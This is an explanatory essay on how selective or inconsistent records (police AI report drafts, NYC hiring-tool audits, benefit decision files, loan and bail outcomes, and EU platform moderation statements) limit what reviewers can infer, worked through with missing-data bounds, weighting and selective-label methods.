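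In KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025), the president of PORAC, a police union group that opposed the bill, said an earlier version would have required agencies to keep every AI-generated draft, interim and final version. He called this a significant burden on short-staffed forces and a source of broad liability. A reviewer who has only the first draft and the final report can see which words changed but not when, and so cannot tell, for example, whether the officer corrected a sentence straight away or after a supervisor objected to it.

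EFF had pointed out that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply with the bill. Axon has since added a feature, dated December 2025 in its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), that keeps the original draft and lets an agency download it. The guide also describes a report on how all of an agency's users have used the program, which partly fixes the search problem that EFF found. But the feature that keeps drafts is off by default, which the guide says gives agencies time to update their policies first. An agency that no law obliges to keep drafts can leave it off.

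An agency can also lose drafts after switching the feature on. One setting deletes a draft once the agency has deleted all the footage it was based on. Axon warns agencies not to use this setting if they have to keep reports for longer than footage, and a California agency in that position would break the law by using it. If an agency redacts a narrative while partly sealing an incident, the system deletes the whole original draft, so the agency has to download a copy first.

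The record can be incomplete even when the first draft is kept. Officers can now type or dictate details before the program writes anything, and the program works them into its text. Axon does not store these details, although the audit trail shows that the officer added something. If the first draft states that the driver smelled of alcohol, but nobody mentions alcohol on the recording, the officer may have entered that detail or the program may have made it up. California defines a first draft as a narrative that AI alone produced, but this kind of draft already contains the officer's contribution, and nobody can separate it from the program's afterwards.

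An agency can make officers change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words before they submit a report. Meeting the minimum is weak evidence that an officer checked the text, because moving words around counts as changing them. The audit trail's record of the incident type and charge level that the officer entered is more revealing. By default, Draft One does not write reports on felonies or arrests, so a supervisor can use this record to see whether an officer was denied a draft, changed the description and tried again.

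Even when a report discloses that AI helped to write it, a reader may not know how much the AI contributed. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes a Draft One report from Gilbert, Arizona, with a disclosure at the end. The court commissioner found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about the AI's contribution. He rejected the felony charge for an unrelated reason. Gilbert's police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county's court who had raised such concerns, so this may be one person's view. However, Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports that the general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association told a 2026 conference that agencies should be ready to prove how a report was created.

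### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

New York City requires records about hiring software, but largely lets employers decide whether they have to produce any. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores job applicants. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year, publish the audit report, and post a notice for applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making, and companies essentially decide for themselves whether their tools do. For example, an employer whose recruiters look briefly at every score can conclude that the software only advises them and that the law does not apply.

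For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers after the city began to require the audits in July 2023. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law did not cover theirs. A job applicant looking at the employer's website sees no audit in any of these cases.

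The 18 published audits are probably not typical. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) rule of thumb for spotting discrimination is that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A tool that shortlists 50% of men and 38% of women falls short, with a ratio of 0.76. Consumer Reports writes that the researchers cited forthcoming work suggesting that many hiring tools do not meet this threshold, and reasoned that employers were therefore more likely to post favourable audits and withhold the others. A published audit that shows bias could attract a lawsuit, and a company's lawyers might advise that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing.

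This is an inference about audits that nobody outside the companies has seen. An employer that received a bad result could also have replaced the software and published an audit of the new one, as one would hope, and the published audits would look just as good. Either way, anyone who averaged the published audits to estimate how biased hiring software is in New York would be using only the results that employers were willing to publish.

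In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews. According to the Comptroller's own summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had particular trouble identifying violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, and applicants are often unaware that AI tools are screening them. An employer that discloses nothing also makes complaints less likely, because people who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain about it.

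RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one. Confirming any of these would require finding out how the company actually used its software. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department kept incomplete documentation and handled complaints inconsistently. They expect stronger enforcement because the department has committed to adopting most of the recommendations.

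The city has a similar problem with its own software. A later report by the Comptroller, described in City & State (2026), found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had included a record number of algorithmic tools. A higher count could mean that agencies are reporting more honestly or that they have bought more software, and it cannot show how many tools they left out.

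### Staff who adapt to being recorded

The people who make decisions can also influence what enters the record, especially if they know who will read it. Chappidi and colleagues call the wider process *accountability capture*. The idea extends the computer scientist Philip Agre's 1993 account of what happens when organisations use computers to track work. An organisation divides the work into units that a computer can represent and specifies how they fit together. It then gets its staff to work in that way, installs recording tools, and analyses the results. Chappidi and colleagues argue that organisations do much the same when they set up records to satisfy a regulator or an internal auditor, and that staff then start to act with the records in mind.

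People may change their behaviour when they know a record is used to check on them. Some employers record when staff tap their badges to enter the office, and some staff now tap in and leave soon afterwards, which is known as "coffee badging". Amazon then began counting only visits of at least two hours. The same could happen in the housing office. A log of opened documents is decent evidence of whether an official read the tenancy agreement, as long as officials don't know that anyone looks at the log. Once a manager starts checking it, a busy official can open every document for two seconds. The log would still be complete and accurate, but a reviewer could no longer use it to find out who read what.

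To find out how common such effects are, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 professionals with software experience through Prolific, an online survey platform. They screened them for experience of working with or managing algorithmic systems until they had 100 full responses, from 21 countries. Of these respondents, 87% said their organisation recorded information automatically, and 16% said their organisation had identified problems in its records, including missing details, irrelevant entries and inconsistencies that nobody could reconcile. The true share with defective records is probably higher, since an organisation that never checks its records will not find the defects.

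Of the 100 respondents, 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One wrote that evasion had been a huge problem at first and that some people "still try to dodge it sometimes". The clearest example of deliberate selection came from the respondent who described staff changing data to fit their performance targets and reverting it after the audits. An auditor who received only the current figures would have seen targets met.

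Staff might do this because the records can be used to judge them. Almost half of the respondents (47%) said that their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. An official who admits in the record that she was unsure about a case may help a future claimant, but she also gives her manager something to use against her. Chappidi and colleagues suggest several ways in which people can appear compliant while undermining a record, such as delaying an entry, describing an event sympathetically or leaving something out, but they did not count how often these happen.

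In the survey, 58 respondents said that record-keeping had changed the organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. A few mentioned better compliance, efficiency or employee wellbeing. One said that employees had become more serious about documenting what was relevant, and another said that they took more care over customers' details. Recording can therefore improve the work it records, so a reviewer should not assume that staff who know about a log are gaming it.

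These figures all come from what people said about their own workplaces, and nobody checked their answers against the records. Someone who manages a record-keeping system has a reason to call it a success, and can report only the evasion they noticed. The 23 respondents had seen or heard of resistance at some point, which does not mean that 23% of staff resist or that 23% of records are unreliable. The account of the altered figures comes from one respondent. It shows that this can happen, but the survey cannot measure how often.

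### Telling deliberate selection from accidental selection

One respondent wrote that some employees were not skilled with technology, "so they tend to evade some of the record keeping processes". A manager might see evasion where the employee sees a confusing form. The records have the same gap in either case, so a reviewer who has only the records cannot tell which explanation is right.

An organisation's reasons for keeping incomplete records can be similarly unclear. IPIC's designers may have wanted to make rejection a nuisance, or they may have wanted to learn from exceptions without burdening staff with routine explanations. One New York employer may have withheld a damaging audit on its lawyers' advice, while another may have a personnel manager who doesn't know about Local Law 144. Neither has an audit on its website, and the first can usually keep its lawyers' advice confidential.

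Draft One is unusual because an Axon manager explained the choice in public. Even so, Axon may have wanted both to avoid disclosure and to follow normal police practice. EFF also obtained an email in which a Frederick police administrator wrote, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them." The email shows that the administrator disliked the attention, but not that the department chose Draft One because the drafts disappeared.

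To work out whether someone deliberately kept a selective record, a reviewer usually needs evidence from outside the case file, such as design documents, emails or the history of the software's settings. Axon now logs each time an administrator changes the settings for keeping drafts, and each time someone downloads a draft or the system deletes one. An entry showing that a police department switched off draft retention would look suspicious if it was dated the day after a defence lawyer asked for a draft, but innocent if the department was doing a general review of storage costs at the time. EFF could obtain emails because American police departments have to answer public records requests. A job applicant in New York has no comparable right to see a private employer's emails, so she is much less likely to find out why the employer posted no audit.

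For some purposes, the reviewer doesn't need to know why a recording rule was written. If officials never have to explain accepting a recommendation, a missing explanation isn't evidence that they had no doubts, whatever the motive for the rule. The motive matters when someone has to decide whether to blame or punish the organisation.

The motive for a recording rule can also change while the records stay the same. The city might have asked officials to explain only their overrides because it wanted to save them time. Years later, its lawyers notice that claimants find it hard to challenge refusals with no recorded grounds, and the city keeps the rule. The selection is now at least partly deliberate, but the software is unchanged and the claim files look the same.

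## What can be inferred from a selective record

Suppose the city made 10,000 decisions on housing benefit in a year, and an auditor wants to know how many were wrong. Only 6,000 have records good enough to show whether the decision was right. The auditor finds that 300 of those, or 5%, were wrong. Whether 5% is a fair estimate for all 10,000 depends on why the other 4,000 lack adequate records.

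### Three kinds of missing records

The statistician Donald Rubin defined three kinds of missing data. Records are *missing completely at random* if the chance of losing one doesn't depend on the case, as with the disk failure mentioned earlier. Then 5% is a fair estimate.

Records are *missing at random* if the chance of having one depends only on facts that the auditor knows for every case. For example, the city may keep fuller files on decisions that went to appeal, and the auditor may have a complete list of appeals. The name is confusing because the gaps can follow a very regular pattern. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, explain that missing and observed values may differ systematically, as long as other observed facts fully explain the difference.

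Records are *missing not at random* if the chance that a record exists depends on the fact it would have shown, even among cases that otherwise look the same. This happens if officials who suspect they have made a mistake tend to write nothing down. According to *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression*, such gaps are much harder to handle because the analyst has to model why the data are missing, case by case.

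The auditor can partly check which kind of missingness applies. If 20% of the recorded decisions went to appeal but only 2% of the unrecorded ones did, the records are not missing completely at random. But such comparisons can't show that appeals explain the whole difference between recorded and unrecorded decisions. As *Diagnosing and Handling Common Violations of Missing at Random* points out, that is a claim about the missing data, so nobody can test it without further assumptions.

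### The best and worst cases

The auditor can still work out limits on the error rate without assuming anything about the missing records. Let *r* be the share of decisions that have a record, *p* the share of recorded decisions that were wrong, and *u* the share of unrecorded decisions that were wrong. Then:

true error rate = *pr* + *u*(1 − *r*)

The auditor can calculate *p*, the error rate among recorded decisions, from the records, and *r*, the share of decisions that were recorded, from a count of all decisions. The error rate among unrecorded decisions, *u*, is unknown, so the true error rate could be anywhere from *pr*, if every unrecorded decision was right, to *pr* + (1 − *r*), if every one was wrong. For the city, *r* is 0.6 and *p* is 0.05, so the true rate is between 3% and 43%.

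The economist Charles Manski analysed bounds of this kind in 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, discusses his example of a researcher who wants to know how likely a homeless person is to have a home six months later. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski stresses that more data of the same quality do not help. The distance between the bounds is always 1 − *r*, the share of records that are missing. If the city made 100,000 decisions and still recorded 60% of them, the range would be 40 percentage points wide, as before.

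Many statisticians have found such ranges too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that in 1954 William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similar worst-case approach for surveys, which Cochran later played down for this reason. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes a similar complaint about worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect, which often include zero and so do not show whether the treatment does anything.

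A range of 3% to 43% is a poor guide to how well the city decides claims, but it shows how little can be inferred from the city's records, which a bare figure of 5% would hide. The range would be narrow if few records were missing. If 98% of decisions were recorded and 5% of those were wrong, the true error rate would be between 4.9% and 6.9%.

To get a narrower range from the same records, the auditor has to assume something about the unrecorded decisions.

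| Assumption about the 4,000 unrecorded decisions | Error rate for all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 3% to 43% |
| At most three times the recorded error rate | 3% to 9% |
| Between half and twice the recorded error rate | 4% to 7% |
| The same as the recorded error rate | 5% |

Manski argues that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He thinks researchers assume that data are missing at random far more often than they can justify, because they and their readers want a single number.

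An auditor can also calculate how bad the missing cases would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, did this with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored possible hidden differences between applicants with and without loans, a credit score appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated the "breakdown" level, the size of hidden differences at which this gap would disappear. Suppose the city claims that fewer than 10% of its decisions are wrong. The claim fails if at least 17.5% of the unrecorded decisions were wrong, three and a half times the error rate among recorded decisions. The city and its critics can then debate whether an error rate that high is plausible.

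New evidence narrows the range without such assumptions. Suppose the auditor picks 400 of the 4,000 unrecorded decisions at random and asks the claimants for their papers. Of these claimants, 300 reply, and 18 of their decisions are wrong. The decisions for the 100 who do not reply could all be correct or all be wrong, so between 4.5% and 29.5% of the sample is wrong. Ignoring sampling error, the error rate for all 10,000 decisions is now between 4.8% and 14.8%.

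### Weighting the records

If records are missing at random, the auditor can correct for it. Suppose the city's 10,000 decisions had these errors and records.

| | Appealed | Not appealed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 360 | 560 |
| Share recorded | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| Recorded decisions | 900 | 2,700 | 3,600 |
| Recorded wrong decisions | 180 | 108 | 288 |

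The true error rate is 5.6%, but the rate among the 3,600 recorded decisions is 8.0% (288 errors). This rate is higher because appealed decisions were wrong more often and the city was three times as likely to record them.

To correct this, the auditor divides each group's recorded errors by that group's recording rate, a method called *inverse probability weighting*. The 180 errors recorded among appealed decisions become 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200, and the 108 recorded among the others become 108 ÷ 0.3 = 360. The total is 560 errors in 10,000 decisions, which is the true rate of 5.6%.

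The method requires every group to have some records. In the immigration example, officials explain only the recommendations they reject, so the recording rate for accepted ones is zero and the auditor cannot divide by it. The auditor is left with the worst-case limits, which show only that an overlooked medical condition affected between 4% and 94% of the cases. Very low recording rates also make the estimate sensitive to small errors. If the city recorded only 1% of the unappealed decisions, each record would stand for 100 decisions, and a single misclassified file would change the estimated error rate by a percentage point.

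More seriously, weighting fails if recording also depends on whether the decision was right. Suppose that, among unappealed decisions, the city records 30% of the correct ones but only 15% of the wrong ones. The files then contain 2,592 correct decisions and 54 wrong ones, or 2,646 out of 9,000, so the auditor calculates a recording rate of 29.4%. Dividing 54 by 0.294 gives about 184 errors instead of the actual 360. Adding the 200 errors from the appealed group gives an estimated error rate of about 3.8%.

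In this case the correction makes the estimate worse. Without weighting, the auditor would have estimated an error rate of 6.6% (234 errors in 3,546 records), which is closer to the true 5.6%.

A reviewer could not detect the mistake from the records, because a city that made only 184 errors in its unappealed decisions, and recorded 29.4% of right and wrong decisions alike, would have exactly the same files. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) states more generally that if recording depends on the outcome, the observed data usually cannot show how likely each outcome was to be recorded. The worst-case range, here from 2.3% to 66.9%, does contain the true rate.

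### Outcomes that never happened

Whether the claimant was entitled to housing benefit in March does not depend on what the city decided, and a good enough file could settle it. But if a bank refuses someone a loan, whether the refusal was a mistake may depend on whether she would have repaid. Even a complete log of the bank's actions would contain no record of repayment or default, because the bank never made the loan.

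*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. A *label* is the outcome that a model tries to predict, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which ones anyone can observe. In the paper's bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates labels that exist for everyone but are hidden from labels that come into existence only after acceptance. Further investigation could uncover a benefit claimant's hidden entitlement, but a loan that the bank never made has no repayments to find.

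In medicine, doctors may order the definitive test only for patients they already suspect of having a disease. The records then don't show whether the other patients have it, so estimates of how well an earlier test detects the disease can be wrong. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns the prediction of acute heart disease, traces this problem to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on "verification bias".

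Selective labels hide some mistakes more than others. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), Alexander D'Amour recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. He could check the software's prediction against repayment data when it would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, but there was no such data when it would have approved a loan that the officer had refused. He adds that bad loans mainly hurt the lender, while wrongful refusals mainly hurt the applicant. The lender's records therefore show the mistakes that cost it money much better than the ones that harm the people it turned away.

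Missing outcomes also make it hard to test for discrimination. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a bank, which lends to 800 of the men and 500 of the women, and 95% of the borrowers in each group repay. The bank may cite the equal repayment rates as a sign of fairness, but a reviewer may want to know what share of the applicants who would repay got a loan in each group. If every refused applicant would have defaulted, the share is 100% for both groups. If every one would have repaid, it is 79% for men and 49% for women. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows analytically that simple solutions do not guarantee fairness when outcomes are missing in this way. It proposes estimating the true disparity with a second model that predicts the missing labels, but warns that these predictions can amplify biases in the available data.

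Software that learns from its own decisions can become overconfident too. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a deliberately simple model with one input and one adjustable weight. The model accepts only people with a particular value of the input, and all of them succeed. When the developer retrains it on their data alone, the best-fitting weight is the largest one allowed, because the data contain no failures that could make a smaller weight fit better.

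*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but that figures based only on observed outcomes may misrepresent it. A provider could therefore report its figures honestly and still mislead a regulator about how accurate the system is for people its customers refused.

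### Estimating what would have happened

Lenders have long tried to guess how refused applicants would have behaved from how similar accepted ones did, a practice called *reject inference*. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind this practice in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. The assumption may fail if, for example, a loan officer refused an applicant because of something the applicant said in an interview but did not record it. The refused applicant then looks just like an accepted one in the data.

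A reviewer can sometimes observe a substitute for the missing outcome. Rambachan and colleagues mention default on other credit products, which could show how someone refused by one bank handled a loan from another. However, the other loan may have been smaller or more expensive, and people whom every bank refused have no such record. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* covers automated trading in digital assets, where the software can keep watching the market after rejecting a trade. Even there, what the market does next is not quite the same as what would have happened if the trade had gone ahead.

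Experts can also judge what the missing outcomes would have been. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such judgments for patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. It does not claim to produce one correct set of labels for all patients. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests using cases on which experts consistently agree. This helps where no accepted cases are comparable, but experts can agree because they share a prejudice. If every loan officer refused applicants from one neighbourhood, their agreement would not show that those applicants would have defaulted.

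### Comparing officials who decide differently

Reviewers can avoid some of this guesswork when some officials are more lenient than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called *contraction*. Suppose a lender distributes applications among its officers at random. The most generous officer approves 900 of 1,000, and 63 of those borrowers default. A stricter officer approves 700 of 1,000, and 42 default. The reviewer takes the generous officer's 900 loans, removes the 200 that the software rates as riskiest, and counts the defaults among the rest. If there are 21, the software's choices would have produced as many loans as the stricter officer's with half the defaults. The reviewer does not have to guess how any of these 700 loans would have turned out, because the generous officer approved them all and the lender knows which borrowers defaulted.

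Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's, partly by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime. These estimates come from a simulation based on past cases, not from courts that used the algorithm.

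Contraction depends on the officials receiving similar cases. If the generous officer handles mostly safe applicants, the comparison is unfair. Contraction also cannot test the software on applicants the generous officer refused. Rambachan and colleagues object that this kind of evaluation produces a single figure when the evidence supports a range.

Manski's approach reports the range of possible values. Suppose three doctors treat similar patients, and the worst-case limits on the chance of surviving under a particular treatment are 40% to 70% for the first doctor's patients, 20% to 60% for the second's and 50% to 100% for the third's. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, which puts it between 50% and 60%. The first doctor's range is the narrowest, but the result would be the same without it. If the three ranges had no value in common, the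 assumption that the chance is the same for all three groups would be wrong.

### Randomising the software's advice

A trial can show whether software improves decisions even though nobody can observe all the mistakes. Suppose a lender gives its officers software advice on 1,000 randomly chosen applications and no advice on another 1,000. Without advice, the officers refuse 250 applicants, and 70 of the 750 they accept later default. With advice, they refuse 300, and 50 of the 700 they accept later default.

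Let *N* be the number of people in each group who would default if they got a loan. The lender does not know *N*, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups. Without advice, the officers refused *N* − 70 people who would have defaulted, so the other 320 − *N* people they refused would have repaid. Adding the 70 bad loans gives 390 − *N* mistakes. The same calculation for the officers with advice gives 400 − *N*. The lender cannot work out either total, but it knows that the advice led to about ten more mistakes.

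In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result and applied it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. For a random selection of bail hearings, a judge received a risk score and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant without a deposit. The judge's decisions matched the recommendations in about 75% of cases when the judge saw them, compared with 70% when the judge did not, but seeing them did not make the decisions significantly more accurate.

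Ben-Michael and colleagues could also put limits on how well the score would have done by itself. Whenever the judge required bail, nobody could observe what the defendant would have done if released without a deposit. This missing outcome affects the comparison between the judge and the score only if the score recommended release, because otherwise both were right or wrong together. Among the cases the judge decided without seeing the score, this disagreement occurred in only 9.4%, because the score was usually harsher when the two differed. If both kinds of mistake count equally, D'Amour's formula applied to the cases decided without the score gives a range of 18.8 percentage points for the difference in error rates. Using both halves of the trial can narrow that range. They found that following the score automatically would have been significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed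 court dates and new violent crime. This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who studied a different algorithm, but it is a reason not to assume that every risk score would produce the gains they simulated.

The trial assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge told a defendant about his score and this changed his behaviour, the calculation would no longer be valid. The calculation also treats refusing a reliable borrower or detaining a harmless defendant as a mistake and assigns it a weight, which people may disagree about. The main obstacle for a reviewer of last year's decisions is that nobody can randomise them now.

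### Choosing some cases at random

An organisation can plan to collect some outcomes that it would otherwise miss. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) considers an insurer that receives ten car accident claims in a day and can investigate only one. Insurers typically investigate the most suspicious claim. Because they rarely check the others, they can learn the wrong signs of fraud. The paper recommends choosing at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. If one claim has a predicted probability of 30% and the other nine have 5% each, the insurer investigates the most suspicious one 40% of the time and each of the others about 7% of the time.

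The insurer sets these chances itself, so it can later use them to weight the results. The paper's simulations suggest that the strategy learns the right pattern over time, but a proof remains for future work. The strategy also requires the insurer to investigate more people it has little reason to suspect. A bank using the same strategy would have to lend to some applicants it expected to default, and a court could hardly release dangerous defendants to collect better data.

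*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* proposes using AI-generated measurements related to the missing outcomes as a cheaper source of extra information. In the housing case, a language model could read all 10,000 claims and estimate which decisions were wrong, including those with no usable record of the result. The standard version of this approach requires the estimates to be related to the actual errors but, once those errors are accounted for, unrelated to whether the official kept a record. That condition may not hold here, because a confusing claim could make the official less likely to write anything down and the language model more likely to misjudge the claim.

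Incomplete outcome data can still support some conclusions about a whole system. Liu and colleagues describe a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make an algorithm one of the best available. If none would, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. A regulator could then object to the algorithm without knowing its true error rate. The result applies to particular measures of accuracy and fairness, and the paper is preliminary, with applications to real data still in preparation.

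### What a single record can prove

A reviewer can establish that one decision was wrong without knowing the error rate. The claimant's form lists three addresses, the January register lists her flat twice, and the software counted four. If these records are authentic and accurate, they prove the mistake even if the city has lost every other file from that year. They would also refute the city's claim, if it made one, that its software never counts an address twice. But 6,000 files without a duplicate address would not prove that there were none among the other 4,000.

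Proven errors also establish a minimum error rate. The auditor who found 300 wrong decisions knows that at least 3% of the 10,000 were wrong, even if every unrecorded decision was right. If the city had promised to keep its error rate below 2%, those 300 errors would be enough to show that it had broken that promise.

One error can lead a reviewer to others with the same cause. Once the city knows that its register listed the Mill Road flat twice, it can search an old copy of the register for other duplicates and check the claims of people who lived at those addresses. The city can correct each error it finds this way, but it cannot use these claims to estimate how often it makes mistakes in general, because they are not a random sample.

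## Records that differ between cases, offices and organisations

An auditor can have a record of every decision and still be unable to compare them. The estimates in the previous section depend on words such as "wrong" and "appealed" meaning the same thing in every file. But offices and companies often record the same kind of event differently, so a reviewer can mistake a difference in record-keeping for a difference in how they treat people.

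### Two records of one refusal

Suppose a claimant moves across the city while her claim is open, so two offices keep a record of it. Overnight, the software proposes refusing the claim, and in the morning an official approves the whole batch of proposals with one click. The two records look like this.

| Field | East office | West office |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | HB-20417 | 7731-C |
| Time of software run | 30 June, 23:30 | 1 July, 00:30 |
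| Automated? | Yes | No |
| Reason | Code 14 | "Landlord's letter doesn't match tenancy dates" |
| Result | Refused | Closed |

Each entry is correct under the rules of the office that made it. East's server uses Coordinated Universal Time, which is an hour behind British Summer Time. East calls a decision automated if the software proposed the result, while West does so only if no person took part. Code 14 covers any problem with evidence of a tenancy, including a missing letter. West also marks a claim as "closed" when someone withdraws it.

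The two files share no case number, and none of their other fields agree, so a reviewer who merges them will probably count two claims, one in each half of the year, with different outcomes.

Smaller clock errors can reverse the recorded order of events. In the Mill Road case, the official opened the claim at 10:41 and confirmed the refusal at 10:43. If the scoring server's clock ran five minutes fast, a score produced at 10:40 would be recorded at 10:45, and the official would seem to have refused the claim before the score existed.

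Different definitions of an automated decision also distort totals. Suppose each office decides 1,000 claims in the same way. The software decides 100 alone, officials approve its proposals in 600, and officials decide the other 300 without it. East counts the approved proposals as automated and reports 70%, while West leaves them out and reports 10%. The reviewer could recount both totals by one definition if the offices had recorded what the software and the official each did in every case, but not if they had recorded only whether the decision was automated.

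### What platforms send to the EU's database

The European Union has this problem on a much larger scale. Its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires companies such as Facebook and TikTok to give users a statement of reasons when restricting their content or accounts. According to Brandes's summary of Article 17, the statement must describe the restriction and, if relevant, where it applies and for how long. It must also give the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automated means, the law or contract term at issue and why the content falls under it, and how the user can seek redress.

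Platforms also send their statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public Transparency Database. It opened in September 2023 and listed more than 4.7 billion statements by November 2026. Most fields take codes from fixed lists, so in principle anyone can compare platforms.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They also checked the statements against the platforms' transparency reports, periodic summaries required by the Digital Services Act.

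For each decision in the database, platforms state whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. Facebook said in its transparency report that it had automatically removed 46.7 million pieces of content in about five months, or 94% of the total. Yet Facebook and Instagram, which both belong to Meta, marked no decisions in the database as fully automated and nearly all as partially automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have chosen this label because staff check the software's accuracy. They disagree with that reading because no human is involved when the software removes a post.

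TikTok's figures differed in the opposite direction. It marked 95% of removals as automated in the database but gave 45% in its report. The report covered only September 2023, which overlaps with the database by six days, so some of the difference could come from the different dates covered.

X, formerly Twitter, marked none of its decisions as automated, although it reported automating 74% of its actions against accounts. According to its statements, it also made every decision on the day the user created the content, which the researchers found very implausible without automation. A ranking of the platforms by automation that put TikTok first and X last would therefore be unreliable.

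Codes for the type of violation cause a similar problem. A platform that removes a nude photograph can file it under "pornography or sexualized content" or under "scope of platform service", a broad category that includes nudity. Nobody can tell from the database alone whether two platforms removed different kinds of content or filed the same kind under different categories.

Fixed lists also need an option for items that do not fit, and platforms use it heavily. Pinterest and LinkedIn listed the content type of every item as "other". YouTube attached the keyword "other" to about 83% of its statements and explained that its "mapping has not yet been completed". Platforms can describe an "other" item in free text, but their labels varied so much that Trujillo and colleagues could not reliably separate the different kinds of accounts and groups. Free text can preserve details that a code would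 lose, but it makes them hard to count.

Sometimes the same field records different facts in different cases. The creation date can be the day someone posted an item or the day they registered their account. If a platform closes a ten-year-old account because of yesterday's post, its response time could appear to be one day or ten years.

The same term can also refer to different things. Under the Digital Services Act, "trusted flaggers" are organisations that national authorities appoint to report illegal content. Snapchat recorded a few hundred notices from "trusted flaggers" before any authority had appointed one, because it had its own programme with the same name.

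*Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and statistical study of the same database, attributed part of the problem to the database's design, which it concluded leaves platforms a lot of discretion. For example, the language of the content was an optional field, and none of the eight social media platforms filled it in.

### Reports in a common format

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that transparency reports were hard to compare because platforms structured them differently. On 1 July 2025, the Commission introduced common templates for the reports and adjusted the database to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' first reports in the new format with the 630 million statements those platforms submitted for the second half of 2025.

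The templates let researchers compare most of the figures with a program, whereas for the earlier study they had to extract them from the reports by hand. But the figures often differed between the two sources. The table shows restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. These figures should be the same in both sources.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
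|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

Facebook and Pinterest each reported a number of restrictions within about 10% of the number they entered in the database, but YouTube reported more than 170 times as many as it entered. X entered none because it submits statements only about illegal content, although Article 17 also covers breaches of a platform's terms.

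Snapchat had the opposite mismatch for restrictions that followed a notice of illegal content. The database contained 1,755,538 of these and Snapchat's report only 2,961. Snapchat might have filed its own-initiative decisions under the wrong heading, but even if all 1.76 million belonged in the table above, the database would still be more than 17 million short of the report.

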